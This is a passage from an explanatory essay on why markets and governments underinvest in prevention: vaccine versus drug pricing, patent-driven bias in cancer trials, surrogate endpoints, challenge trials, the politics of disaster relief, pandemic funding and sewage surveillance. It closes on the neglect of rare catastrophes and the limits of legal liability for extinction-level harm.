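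A company with a cure can wait until those 19 are ill and charge each $100,000, for a total of $1.9 million. A company with a vaccine has to sell it before anyone is ill, when people with a 10 percent risk will pay only $10,000. At that price all 100 people buy it and the company earns $1 million. At $100,000 only the ten people who are certain to fall ill buy it, and it again earns $1 million.

The vaccine would prevent the same harm that the drug would cure, but its maker can't collect as much of the value. The ten people at high risk would pay $10,000 at the low price for something worth $100,000 to them, while the other 90 wouldn't buy the vaccine at the high price. The drug maker avoids this problem because everyone who is ill values the cure equally. If all 100 people had the same 19 percent risk, the vaccine maker could charge $19,000 each and earn $1.9 million, the same as the drug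 maker.

Suppose the vaccine would cost $1.1 million to develop and the drug $1.8 million. The company develops the drug, so society spends $700,000 more than necessary. If the drug would instead cost $2 million, the company develops neither, although the vaccine would bring $1.9 million of benefit for $1.1 million.

In general, if S(x) is the share of people whose risk is at least x, then

vaccine revenue / drug revenue = (largest value of x × S(x)) / average risk

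In the example, x × S(x) is 0.10 at both sensible prices and the average risk is 0.19, so the vaccine earns 53 percent as much as the drug. Adding 900 people with a 1 percent risk brings the drug maker another $900,000, because nine of them will fall ill. The vaccine maker gains nothing, because selling to all 1,000 people at $1,000 each still brings in $1 million. Adding another 9,000 people with a 0.1 percent risk has the same effect, and the vaccine then earns 27 percent as much as the drug. The gap is therefore widest for rare diseases that threaten a few people much more than everyone else.

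The example assumes a single seller that can't tell who is at high risk and so charges everyone the same price. Buyers know their own risk and pay for themselves. Both products work perfectly, have no side effects and cost nothing to manufacture. Kremer and Snyder relax several of these assumptions and find that an insurer or government buying for everyone narrows the gap but doesn't close it if hold-up is still possible.

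### Which diseases fit the argument

Kremer and Snyder used a US health survey to estimate the gap for three conditions. For HIV and for human papillomavirus (HPV), a much more common infection that can cause cancer, they inferred each person's risk mainly from the number of sexual partners. For heart attacks they used age, smoking, cholesterol and similar factors. The table gives what a preventive would earn as a share of what a treatment would earn.

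| Condition | People differ only in risk | People also differ in income |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 27% | 38% |
| HPV | 55% | 80% |
| Heart attack | 43% | 62% |

These results come from a model, not sales figures, and a small share of a huge market can still be very profitable. Statins, taken to prevent heart attacks, have been among the best-selling drugs in history. In a follow-up, *Preventives Versus Treatments Redux* (2018), Kremer and Snyder estimate that the bias could cause a loss equal to 62 percent of the global gain from curing HIV, but only if development costs happen to lead the company to make the worst choice.

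Kremer and Snyder also checked whether drugs and vaccines existed for 58 infectious diseases that US health authorities track. Drugs existed for 76 percent and vaccines for 37 percent. They classed a disease as having concentrated risk if, for example, it spread through sex or animal contact, or mainly affected hospital patients. Vaccines were 41 percentage points less likely to exist for these diseases than for the others, while drugs were only 5 points less likely. After allowing for the type of organism and other factors, the difference between the two effects was 33 points.

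The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is fragile. When Kremer and Snyder left out sexually transmitted infections, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among the works that RePEc lists as citing *Preventives Versus Treatments*, none has a title that indicates an independent replication.

Firms can also be biased toward prevention. Only about 5 percent of polio infections cause any symptoms, and about 0.5 percent cause severe nerve damage. People can't know beforehand how badly polio would affect them, so they would place similar values on a vaccine, whereas the value patients place on a drug would vary widely with how sick they were. Companies developed polio vaccines but never found a good drug, though Kremer and Snyder accept that the science may explain this.

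Firms may also develop treatments first because they can test them on fewer people. US regulators approved Gilead's long-acting HIV drug lenacapavir as a treatment in 2022 and as a preventive in 2025. The main treatment trial had 72 patients, all of whom already had the virus. One of the main prevention trials needed more than 5,000 young women, because most participants in such a trial would never have caught HIV anyway.

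### Patents that run during the trial

A US patent expires 20 years after the company applies for it. Drug companies usually apply before they test a drug in people, since a rival might otherwise patent it first. A drug that needs 3 years of trials has 17 years of protected sales, while one that needs 18 years has 2.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for the effects of this in cancer research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, and this takes longest to show in patients who would have lived for years anyway. The paper compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One, sponsored by a company, took 3 years and tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread widely. The other took 18 years, tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread and relied on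 the government's National Cancer Institute.

They then counted trials registered between 1973 and 2011:

| Patients | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | No figure, but few | More than 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
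| No cancer yet (prevention) | – | Fewer than 500 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer clinical trials. Adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

This could instead be because dying patients want new drugs more urgently, or because outcomes for early cancers are harder to improve. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted early markers of benefit, such as blood cell counts. For a given survival rate, these blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers, and their trials didn't become rarer as survival rose. Among patients with very short survival, for whom an early marker saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it less likely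 that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

### How much of this is a distortion?

A government that owned the drug company would also prefer short trials. Long trials cost more, patients wait longer for the benefit, and a better product may appear in the meantime. Prevention also has to be safer than treatment, because most people who take it would have stayed healthy without it. These are good reasons to do less long-term research, so a company's reluctance is a distortion only to the extent that it exceeds what they justify.

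Suppose two drugs would bring the same yearly benefit once on sale, but one needs 3 years of trials and the other 18. At a discount rate of about 5 percent, the slower drug is worth 46 percent as much to society as the faster one. A company that discounts at the same rate but earns money only until the patent ends values the slower drug at just 8 percent of the faster one. The fall from 100 to 46 reflects a real cost of waiting, and the fall from 46 to 8 is the distortion. If managers are also more impatient than society, the distortion is larger. (This is ordinary discounting over a few decades, which raises fewer moral problems than discounting across generations.)

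Budish and colleagues looked for this distortion by comparing publicly and privately funded trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. If public funders chose the trials society would want, about two-thirds of the companies' reluctance was justified and one-third was a distortion. But public funders may deliberately take on the long trials that companies avoid, which would make the one-third estimate too high. They also often test drugs that companies have already developed, which would make it too low.

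The history of cancer prevention supports the same conclusion. By 2011 the FDA had approved six products to prevent cancer. All six had relied either on publicly funded trials, as tamoxifen did for breast cancer, or on early markers. The cervical cancer vaccines, for example, used HPV infection as a marker, so their makers didn't have to wait decades for cancers to appear.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because most cancers lacked the early markers available for blood cancers. They value the loss at $89 billion, with a range of $7 billion to $172 billion. Faster trials would help patients even if companies already chose their research perfectly, so this figure is not the cost of the distortion in those choices.

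In *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, the statistician Chris Barker objects that their registry covers only trials with some National Cancer Institute sponsorship. Its company trials may therefore not be typical, which would make the comparison of public with private trials less reliable. But in Barker's own count of industry-sponsored trials from a broader registry, only 2.3 percent aimed at prevention, while 90.1 percent aimed at treatment.

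*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and argues that this contradicts Budish and colleagues because patients with several of these cancers live a long time. The objection is weak because these are also among the most common cancers, so companies may choose them for their large markets despite the longer trials.

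### Can early markers be trusted?

Statins reached the market because companies could show within months that the drugs lowered cholesterol, instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. The link between cholesterol and heart disease came largely from the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades. No company had much reason to pay for such a study, because rivals could use the results too.

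An unreliable marker can lead doctors to use drugs that don't help. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviews markers for colorectal cancer and finds that the time patients live without their cancer returning accounts for 92 percent of the variation between trials in treatments' effect on survival. In patients whose cancer has already spread, the time before it grows accounts for only 55 percent, and tumour shrinkage for 33 percent.

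NHS's *Availability of evidence of benefits on overall survival and quality of life* describes a study of 54 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2012. At approval, there was no evidence that 36 of them helped patients live longer or better, and after a median of 4.4 years on the market, only five of the 36 had been shown to extend survival. Avastin is a well-known case. According to the limbic, a medical news site, the FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials didn't show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

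A drug can improve a marker and still increase deaths. *Improving Methods to Collect and Analyze Overall Survival Data*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), cites the BELLINI trial in patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Adding the drug venetoclax kept the disease under control for longer, but more of the patients who took it died. Regulators have continued to add markers where the evidence is better. AACR's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival* reports that the FDA now accepts tests for tiny numbers of remaining cancer cells as grounds for early approval of myeloma drugs.

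### Changing what companies earn

IFP, an innovation policy think tank, argues that reliable early markers would draw more investment into diseases that people survive for a long time. It describes the 112 percent figure for blood cancers as an increase in private research, but that figure includes publicly funded trials. In the 2019 slides *What inventions are we missing?*, Williams concludes that the cancer results support using early markers and subsidizing slow research but can't provide direct evidence about patents.

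The theory favours changing patents, and US law already does so in part. It can extend a drug's patent by half the time spent in trials, up to five years. In the example above, the drug with 18 years of trials would get 7 years of protected sales instead of 2, which would raise its value to the company from 8 to 24 percent of the faster drug's. Since 2010, makers of biological products, including vaccines, have also had 12 years of protection against copies, counted from approval. Twelve years of protected sales would raise the figure to 37 percent, fairly close to the 46 percent for society. Limited patent time is therefore a weaker explanation for missing vaccines than for missing pills. Longer protection also keeps prices high for longer, and the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) mentions a concern that stronger patents can hold back later research.

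None of this solves the vaccine maker's pricing problem. Kremer and Snyder suggest subsidies for that. In their example, the company earns the same at either price, so a subsidy of $1,000 a dose is enough to make it choose the lower one. With the subsidy, it earns $1.1 million from selling to 100 people, compared with $1.01 million from selling to ten. The government spends $100,000, and everyone gets vaccinated. But to make the vaccine as profitable as the drug, the government would have to promise $1.9 million before the research began.

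The United States has had something close to such a promise. An expert committee recommends vaccines for public subsidy if they are good value, and Kremer and Snyder report that companies take this into account when they set prices. In June 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee, which probably made it harder for companies to predict its recommendations.

### Proof when the disease is absent

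A new pandemic virus would threaten almost everyone, so people's risks would differ less than they do for HIV, and the gap Kremer and Snyder describe should be small. Proving that a vaccine works is a bigger obstacle. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 43,000 people, but its main result rested on 170 cases, 162 of them among people who received a placebo. For a disease 100 times rarer, the same evidence would take about 4.3 million people or 100 times as long. No trial of a smallpox vaccine would be large enough, because vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980.

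An outbreak can also end before a trial does. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial of a Zika vaccine that enrolled more than 2,000 people in the Americas. The epidemic faded, and too few participants caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

Since 2002 the United States has had a procedure, the Animal Rule, for products against deadly or disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. According to the FDA, a company can use it when testing effectiveness in people isn't feasible. The company uses well-controlled studies of animals with a similar disease, normally in more than one species, to show that the product works, and tests its safety in people as usual. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* says that, where possible, patients must be told before treatment that the evidence of effectiveness comes only from animals.

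The FDA approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat in 2018 based on its efficacy in animals and safety data from 359 healthy people who took it. More than 90 percent of monkeys infected with mpox, a related virus, survived when they got an adequate dose. Mpox later spread among people, which allowed researchers to test tecovirimat in patients. In 2024 two trials, one in the Democratic Republic of Congo and one international, found that patients' sores healed no faster with the drug than with a placebo. Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox, especially if patients take it early. But the trials show that results in animals may not carry over to people, and that uncertainty affects governments deciding whether to stockpile the drug as well as its maker.

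Regulators can also judge a vaccine by antibody levels instead of counting cases. In 2023 the FDA approved Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, because it produced levels of antibodies that were likely to protect people. In August 2025 the agency suspended the licence after reports of serious side effects, noting that nobody had yet confirmed the vaccine's benefit in people. Early approval got the vaccine to travellers sooner, but it left regulators with little evidence of benefit to weigh against the harm.

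### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers can also create the missing cases by deliberately infecting volunteers in a human challenge trial. The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 largely on such evidence. Among volunteers who drank cholera bacteria, the vaccine was 90 percent effective ten days after vaccination and 80 percent effective after three months. The trial needed fewer than 200 people because the researchers controlled who was exposed. Few people objected, because doctors can reliably cure cholera with fluids and antibiotics.

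The dispute is about diseases that doctors can't reliably cure. In 2020 tens of thousands of people offered to be infected with the COVID-19 virus to speed up vaccine testing. Supporters argued that the risk to healthy young adults was small, that society lets people donate a kidney or fight fires, and that each month saved could prevent many thousands of deaths. Opponents replied that volunteers couldn't properly consent because nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. They added that results in the young might not apply to the old, and that a death could damage trust in vaccines. Deliberate infection research also has an ugly history. From the 1950s, for example, researchers infected disabled children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution.

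Researchers in Britain infected their first volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in March 2021, three months after ordinary trials had led to the first approved vaccines. Of the 34 people in the main analysis, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill. Scientists learned a good deal about the infection from the trial, but vaccine makers hadn't needed the trial because COVID-19 was so common.

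Zika is a better argument for challenge trials. In 2017 an ethics panel convened by the NIH advised against one for the time being, partly because volunteers might infect sexual partners or harm a fetus, and partly because ordinary trials still seemed possible. The epidemic then faded. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have since infected small groups of volunteers under close supervision, which suggests that the risks were manageable, though the panel couldn't have known this at the time.

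Nobody proposes infecting volunteers with smallpox or Ebola, so for the deadliest diseases researchers have to test vaccines in animals or be ready to start a trial when an outbreak begins. When the Sudan species of Ebola virus broke out in Uganda in 2022, experimental vaccines arrived after the last patient had fallen ill. In 2025 researchers had doses and a trial plan ready in the country, and they started vaccinating patients' contacts four days after the government declared a new outbreak. The outbreak ended after about a dozen confirmed cases, probably too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

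## Why governments pay for relief more readily than prevention

Uganda had Ebola vaccine doses ready in 2025 because someone had paid for them before the outbreak. When companies won't pay for such protection, governments are usually responsible for it, but politicians often gain more from spending after a disaster than before one.

Suppose a mayor with a four-year term can build a levee for $10 million. The river has a 5 percent chance of flooding the town in any year, and a flood would do $40 million of damage. The levee would save an average of $2 million a year and recover its cost in about five years. But if construction takes a year, there is an 86 percent chance that no flood comes in the three years before the election, and voters will have paid higher taxes without seeing any benefit. Even if the river rises and the levee holds, few people will picture the flood they escaped. Most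 of the benefit will also come under later mayors, who may get the credit. A mayor who builds nothing and provides relief after a flood helps people who know what they lost.

### How American counties voted

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters behave this way. The study combined records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in about 3,100 US counties with results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and emergency planning. The study compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county's usual politics could not explain the results.

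Disaster relief can win votes for the party in power. In the United States, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Only money paid directly to individuals had this effect, not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. In Germany, the government's relief effort after the Elbe flooded in 2002 raised the main governing party's vote by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas.

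Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the data rule out an effect as large as that of relief. Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Relief in the election year won about as many votes as relief over the three years before the election, so voters weren't simply forgetful. But preparedness spending came to only about $1 per person over three years, so few voters probably noticed it.

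Federal spending fits these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending grew from $5 per person before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person.

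### Where the $15 figure comes from

Healy and Malhotra are best known for their estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They compared each county's damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two four-year election cycles, and found that 1 percent more spending led to about 0.105 percent less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle nationally, so a 0.105 percent reduction would save about $49.4 million. The 1 percent increase in preparedness spending would cost $6.7 million, so each extra dollar would save $7.37 in a single cycle.

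A levee keeps working after that, so the estimate also includes savings from later cycles. The calculation uses an interest rate of 4 percent a year and a 6 percent annual loss in the value of the works. On those assumptions, the first cycle's savings are worth about $5.00 today, the second's $3.39 and the third's $2.30. The savings from all cycles total about $15.

The estimate is well known but imprecise. The standard error of the 0.105 figure alone implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27. Healy and Malhotra also warn that $15 is an average, and that the next dollar will probably save less. On the other hand, the estimate includes only damage to property and crops, not deaths.

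Petkov (2021), in *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation*, criticizes the damage records behind the estimate because they often split a storm's losses equally among all the counties in a forecast zone. Healy and Malhotra split the losses by population instead, but that is accurate only if a storm hits everyone in the zone about equally hard. Petkov used insurance claims and relief records for 904 coastal counties and found that each dollar spent on protection saved $1.13 within five years and close to $3 over twenty. This spending included projects that counties had paid for themselves, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

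Some projects do much worse. Petkov cites a $261 million system of sand dunes that saved the government $46 million after Hurricane Sandy, though later storms may add to the savings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Preparedness Payoff* gives a higher estimate of $13 saved per dollar spent, but $6 of this is an assumption in its model and the other $7 is the median result for 25 simulated disasters.

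Even a return of $3 per dollar would show that prevention is underfunded if additional spending returned as much as the average. But $15 per dollar is not a sound estimate of the return on a larger budget.

### Voters who suspect waste

Voters may have a sensible reason not to reward prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. These voters are fully rational and know that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect most politicians and would punish one who spent more.

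As a simplified example, suppose half of all mayors are honest and propose a levee only when the town needs one, which is one time in five. The other half always propose one to please a building company. Out of every ten mayors, on average, one honest mayor and five of the others will propose a levee. Voters who can't judge the flood risk should therefore conclude that a mayor who proposes a levee has only a 1-in-6 chance of being honest. An honest mayor who wants to be re-elected may then leave a necessary levee unbuilt. Relief avoids this problem because everyone can see that the flood happened.

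A laboratory experiment supports part of this account. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust* describes how political scientist Talbot Andrews and others gave students real money and asked them to contribute to preventing simulated disasters. Leaders knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. When leaders could profit from exaggerating, the students trusted them less and contributed less. Andrews suggests that governments commit prevention money to a specific plan in advance, so voters can see where it will go.

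### What people say they want

Support for prevention is much higher in surveys than the election results suggest. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparation. That is a far larger share than preparation received from the federal government between 1985 and 2010, when, by their count, spending on relief was about thirty times as high.

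People who were told that earlier investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparation. Patient people also gave more, but having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference. More than 30 percent of respondents opposed or were indifferent to building a local dam, even though it would cost less than the damage it would prevent in a single flood.

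*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69 percent would give prevention priority over relief and 20 percent would do the reverse. Republicans and people with little trust in government also preferred prevention, and the preference persisted in a second survey in 2023. Respondents did not consider the risk of corruption and waste a particularly good reason to prefer relief, which counts against Gailmard and Patty's explanation.

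The survey also described governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised disaster spending, which required higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did.

People can overstate their support in surveys because their answers have no consequences for them, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 proposals from state legislatures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster prevention. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with about 75 percent of all proposals from state legislatures. Some of these votes came soon after a disaster, when support was probably at its highest. In 2006, for example, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood protection after a campaign that reminded them of Katrina.

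### Why votes and surveys disagree

The election results don't necessarily contradict the surveys, because voters may approve of prevention spending but can't reward it if they don't know about it. Researchers tell survey respondents that a governor spent money on prevention and ask what they think of it. In a real election, most voters have never heard about the new flood wall, whereas relief arrives amid heavy news coverage and sometimes as a cheque.

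Politicians may add to the problem by misjudging voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research in which legislators wrongly believed that the public cared more about relief than about preparedness. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise work on prevention, so voters don't hear about it and the belief goes uncorrected.

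If lack of information is the main cause, prevention that people can see should win votes, and one case suggests that it does. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which involved local businesses and residents in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote for the president's party rose by about 1.9 points more in those communities than elsewhere. But FEMA chose the communities, and they may have differed from others in ways that affected the vote. The next administration cancelled the programme in 2001.

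Interest in prevention can also fade. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and flood walls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their main concern. The questions were different and much repair had been done by then, so the real fall in interest was probably smaller.

### Bursts of money for pandemics

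Public health budgets have followed a similar pattern. Before the anthrax letters of 2001, the US health department spent about $300 million a year on preparing for biological attacks. The next year it had about $3 billion, of which more than $900 million went to state and local health departments through a grant programme. By 2024 the programme's funding had fallen to $735 million, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025). Prices had risen by about 75 percent, so the grants had lost more than half their real value.

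The next large burst of funding came in December 2014, when Congress approved about $5.4 billion in response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Part of it paid for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, to help other countries detect outbreaks. As that money ran down in early 2018, the CDC prepared to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress then raised the regular budget for it, which prevented some of the cuts.

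When Zika spread between bursts of emergency funding, officials paid for the response partly by weakening preparations for other emergencies. The White House asked Congress for $1.9 billion in February 2016. Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September, after the summer mosquito season. In the meantime, officials took more than $500 million from Ebola funds and $44 million from state and local preparedness grants.

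COVID-19 brought far more money, including over $7 billion in 2021 for public health workers. In March 2025 the health department cancelled about $11.4 billion of pandemic-era grants, a few months before it cancelled the mRNA vaccine contracts. Courts blocked the grant cuts in the states that sued.

The CDC's regular budget has changed much less than these events suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) shows that core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has been roughly flat since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. So the cycle consists mostly of short bursts of funding on top of a flat budget. Some decline after a burst is reasonable because a state needs to build a laboratory only once, but health departments can't easily hire permanent staff with money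 that runs out in two years.

A stable budget doesn't guarantee stable protection. Congress kept the CDC's funding almost level for 2026, but by May the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff than in late 2024, a fall of 28 percent, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). *Public health needs steady budgets* (Crowley, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the government suspended about $600 million in health grants to four states before a court stopped it.

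The administration has proposed $5.5 billion for the CDC's core work in 2027, about 41 percent less than in 2026. Trust for America's Health puts the real reduction at 31 percent, because some programmes would move to other agencies. The group campaigns for larger public health budgets, but this adjustment makes the cut look smaller.

International funding has been smaller still. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year in outside funding to prepare for pandemics. A new Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years, less than a fifth of the estimated need for a single year. The United States, long the WHO's largest donor, left the organization in January 2026.

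### Early warning from sewage

Monitoring sewage for viruses is an example of protection that began with emergency money. Infected people often shed a virus's genetic material before they see a doctor, and many never see one. A single sample from a treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people.

Most programmes use PCR, a method that copies a short, known stretch of a pathogen's genetic material until there is enough to measure. It is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only the pathogens that testers have chosen to look for. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage, health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine, and no case of paralysis followed.

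Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and a computer compares them with known organisms. It can pick up a virus that nobody was looking for, possibly including an engineered one. But nearly all the fragments come from harmless bacteria and other material, so the laboratory has to read a huge number to find a few from a new virus.

An example with invented round numbers shows how spending affects the timing of a warning. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city has caught a new virus in the past week, one in 10 million sequenced fragments comes from the virus. Suppose also that analysts need ten such fragments to raise an alarm and that sequencing costs $1,000 per billion fragments. Sequencing a billion fragments a week would cost $52,000 a year and detect the virus once 0.1 percent of the city was catching it each week. Sequencing ten billion a week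 would cost $520,000 a year and detect it at 0.01 percent. If infections double every week, the extra $468,000 a year would provide a warning about 3.3 weeks earlier.

An intermediate method captures fragments from thousands of known human viruses before sequencing them. Researchers in Texas used it to find measles in Houston sewage collected on 7 January 2025, before the city had reported any cases that year.

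The CDC set up a national sewage monitoring system in September 2020, which grew to cover about 40 percent of the population. It cost about $125 million a year, or roughly $1 per person covered, and relied heavily on COVID-19 emergency money. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting this to about $25 million. It also requested $52 million for Biothreat Radar, a new system to detect unfamiliar threats, so it still supported some early warning. Charitable donors have paid for much of the American work on metagenomic monitoring, including the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that samples sewage in several cities.

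England acted faster, ending its sewage monitoring for COVID-19 in March 2022, when the system covered most of the population. The London polio samples came from a separate, older programme that the government had kept.

The American system costs $125 million a year. If a $16 trillion pandemic happens once a century, as assumed earlier, the system would pay for itself by reducing the expected loss by only about 0.08 percent, even without counting its use against ordinary diseases.

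A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Chinese laboratories had sequenced much of the COVID-19 virus from patients by the end of December 2019, and governments everywhere knew of the outbreak by late January, but many did little in February. Three more weeks of warning would have helped governments with tests and masks ready much more than governments without them.

One way to keep a protective system funded may be to give it everyday uses, as weather forecasting has. Better hurricane forecasts since 2007 have cut the total cost of the average US hurricane by about $5 billion, but people also use the weather service every day. Similarly, sewage monitoring can help hospitals plan for flu each winter, which gives it regular users who would object if it closed.

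### Making the money last

Governments have tried several ways to protect prevention funding from yearly budget fights. In 2010, for example, Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which receives money every year without a new vote. The original law would have raised it to $2 billion a year by 2015, but in 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion from its future payments, largely to avoid a cut in what Medicare paid doctors. The fund received $1.525 billion in 2026, before automatic cuts, and supplied about 15 percent of the CDC's core budget. However, the CDC's overall funding was flat during the fund's first decade, which suggests that the fund partly replaced regular funding. The administration's 2027 budget would abolish it.

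Congress made a firmer commitment to Project BioShield. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion for ten years to buy medicines against biological and other attacks, so that companies would know the money existed. The government cancelled the first large contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, in 2006 after the company missed a deadline. The programme later bought about a dozen products for the national stockpile. Congress diverted some of the money to other uses, and after the ten years it went back to setting the amount annually.

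A small reserve worked well in 2020. In 2018, Congress had created a fund for sudden outbreaks, and the health department drew $105 million from it in the first weeks of COVID-19, before Congress passed its first emergency bill in March. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme, set up after Ebola, had stricter conditions for payment and released $196 million only in April, after the virus had spread around the world.

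Another approach ties prevention funding to relief spending. Under a 2018 law, FEMA can set aside an amount equal to 6 percent of certain disaster spending for projects that reduce future damage, so prevention money grows after bad years without a separate vote. FEMA cancelled the resulting grant programme in April 2025, calling it wasteful. The law gave states grounds to sue, and a federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful that December.

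Targets written into law have a mixed record. The deadline Congress set in 2005 for finding asteroids passed with less than half the work done, because the law didn't provide the money to meet it. A European law adopted in 2024 requires countries to set up systems for monitoring public health through sewage, but lets each country choose most of what to test for, so the result could be anything from a serious warning network to a few routine tests.

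The Netherlands combines legal targets for flood protection with dedicated funding and separate agencies. Dutch law sets a safety standard for each stretch of the main flood defences. Regional water boards, which hold their own elections and collect their own taxes, maintain most of these defences. The boards and the national government share the cost of strengthening them, and the government plans spending from a national fund more than a decade ahead. Dyke work has been slower and more expensive than planned, but the country has had no flood on the scale of the one in 1953, which killed 1,836 people.

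This arrangement would be hard to copy for pandemics. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, so voters hardly need reminding of the danger, and the water boards are centuries older than the national government. Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, argues more generally that governments prepare when their leaders have a motive and the state can do the work, and that past disasters can supply the motive. Dutch engineers had warned before the 1953 flood that the dykes were too low, but the government agreed to pay for the largest works only afterwards.

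## Disasters that have never happened

There has never been a famine after a nuclear war or a pandemic from an engineered virus, so nobody remembers one the way the Dutch remember the flood of 1953. Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that societies neglect such rare and enormous dangers for reasons that don't apply to ordinary ones.

The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which, for example, each fishing crew gains by catching more, but together they ruin the fishery. The crews get some warning, because catches shrink and prices rise for years before the fish run out. Wiener, a law professor, had pointed out in a 2005 book review that a rare catastrophe may come with no such warning.

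Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect of disasters that have never happened, according to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a lecture summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no examples of these disasters. People also grow numb as the number of possible deaths rises. Finally, the threat of punishment does little to deter carelessness if the disaster might leave nobody to sue or punish.

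### Too little fear before, too much after

*High impact low probability events*, a research review, finds that people often prepare too little before a rare disaster and overreact once they have seen vivid pictures of one. US spending on domestic security after September 2001 fits this pattern.

Strong emotion can make people ignore the odds. In an experiment described in Sunstein's *Probability Neglect*, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) argues that frightened people also exaggerate how much a protective measure will help.

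Rarity alone doesn't explain neglect. Wiener's 2005 review mentions research by Paul Slovic and others showing that people sometimes overrate rare risks they dread. Neglect seems to depend on whether people can picture the event. A small disaster can also give them the wrong picture. Yudkowsky (2008) describes how people who have lived through minor floods treat those floods as the worst that can happen.

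Wiener suggests telling the two mistakes apart by comparing public and expert concern. The public usually worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, while experts worry more than the public about uncommon ones. Greater concern among experts is a useful sign of neglect but not proof, because people who spend their careers on a danger may overestimate it.

### Nobody left to sue

An AI company that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose everything it owns, but if it caused human extinction, no court would exist to take anything from it. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil makes the same point about any disaster severe enough to stop the legal system from working.

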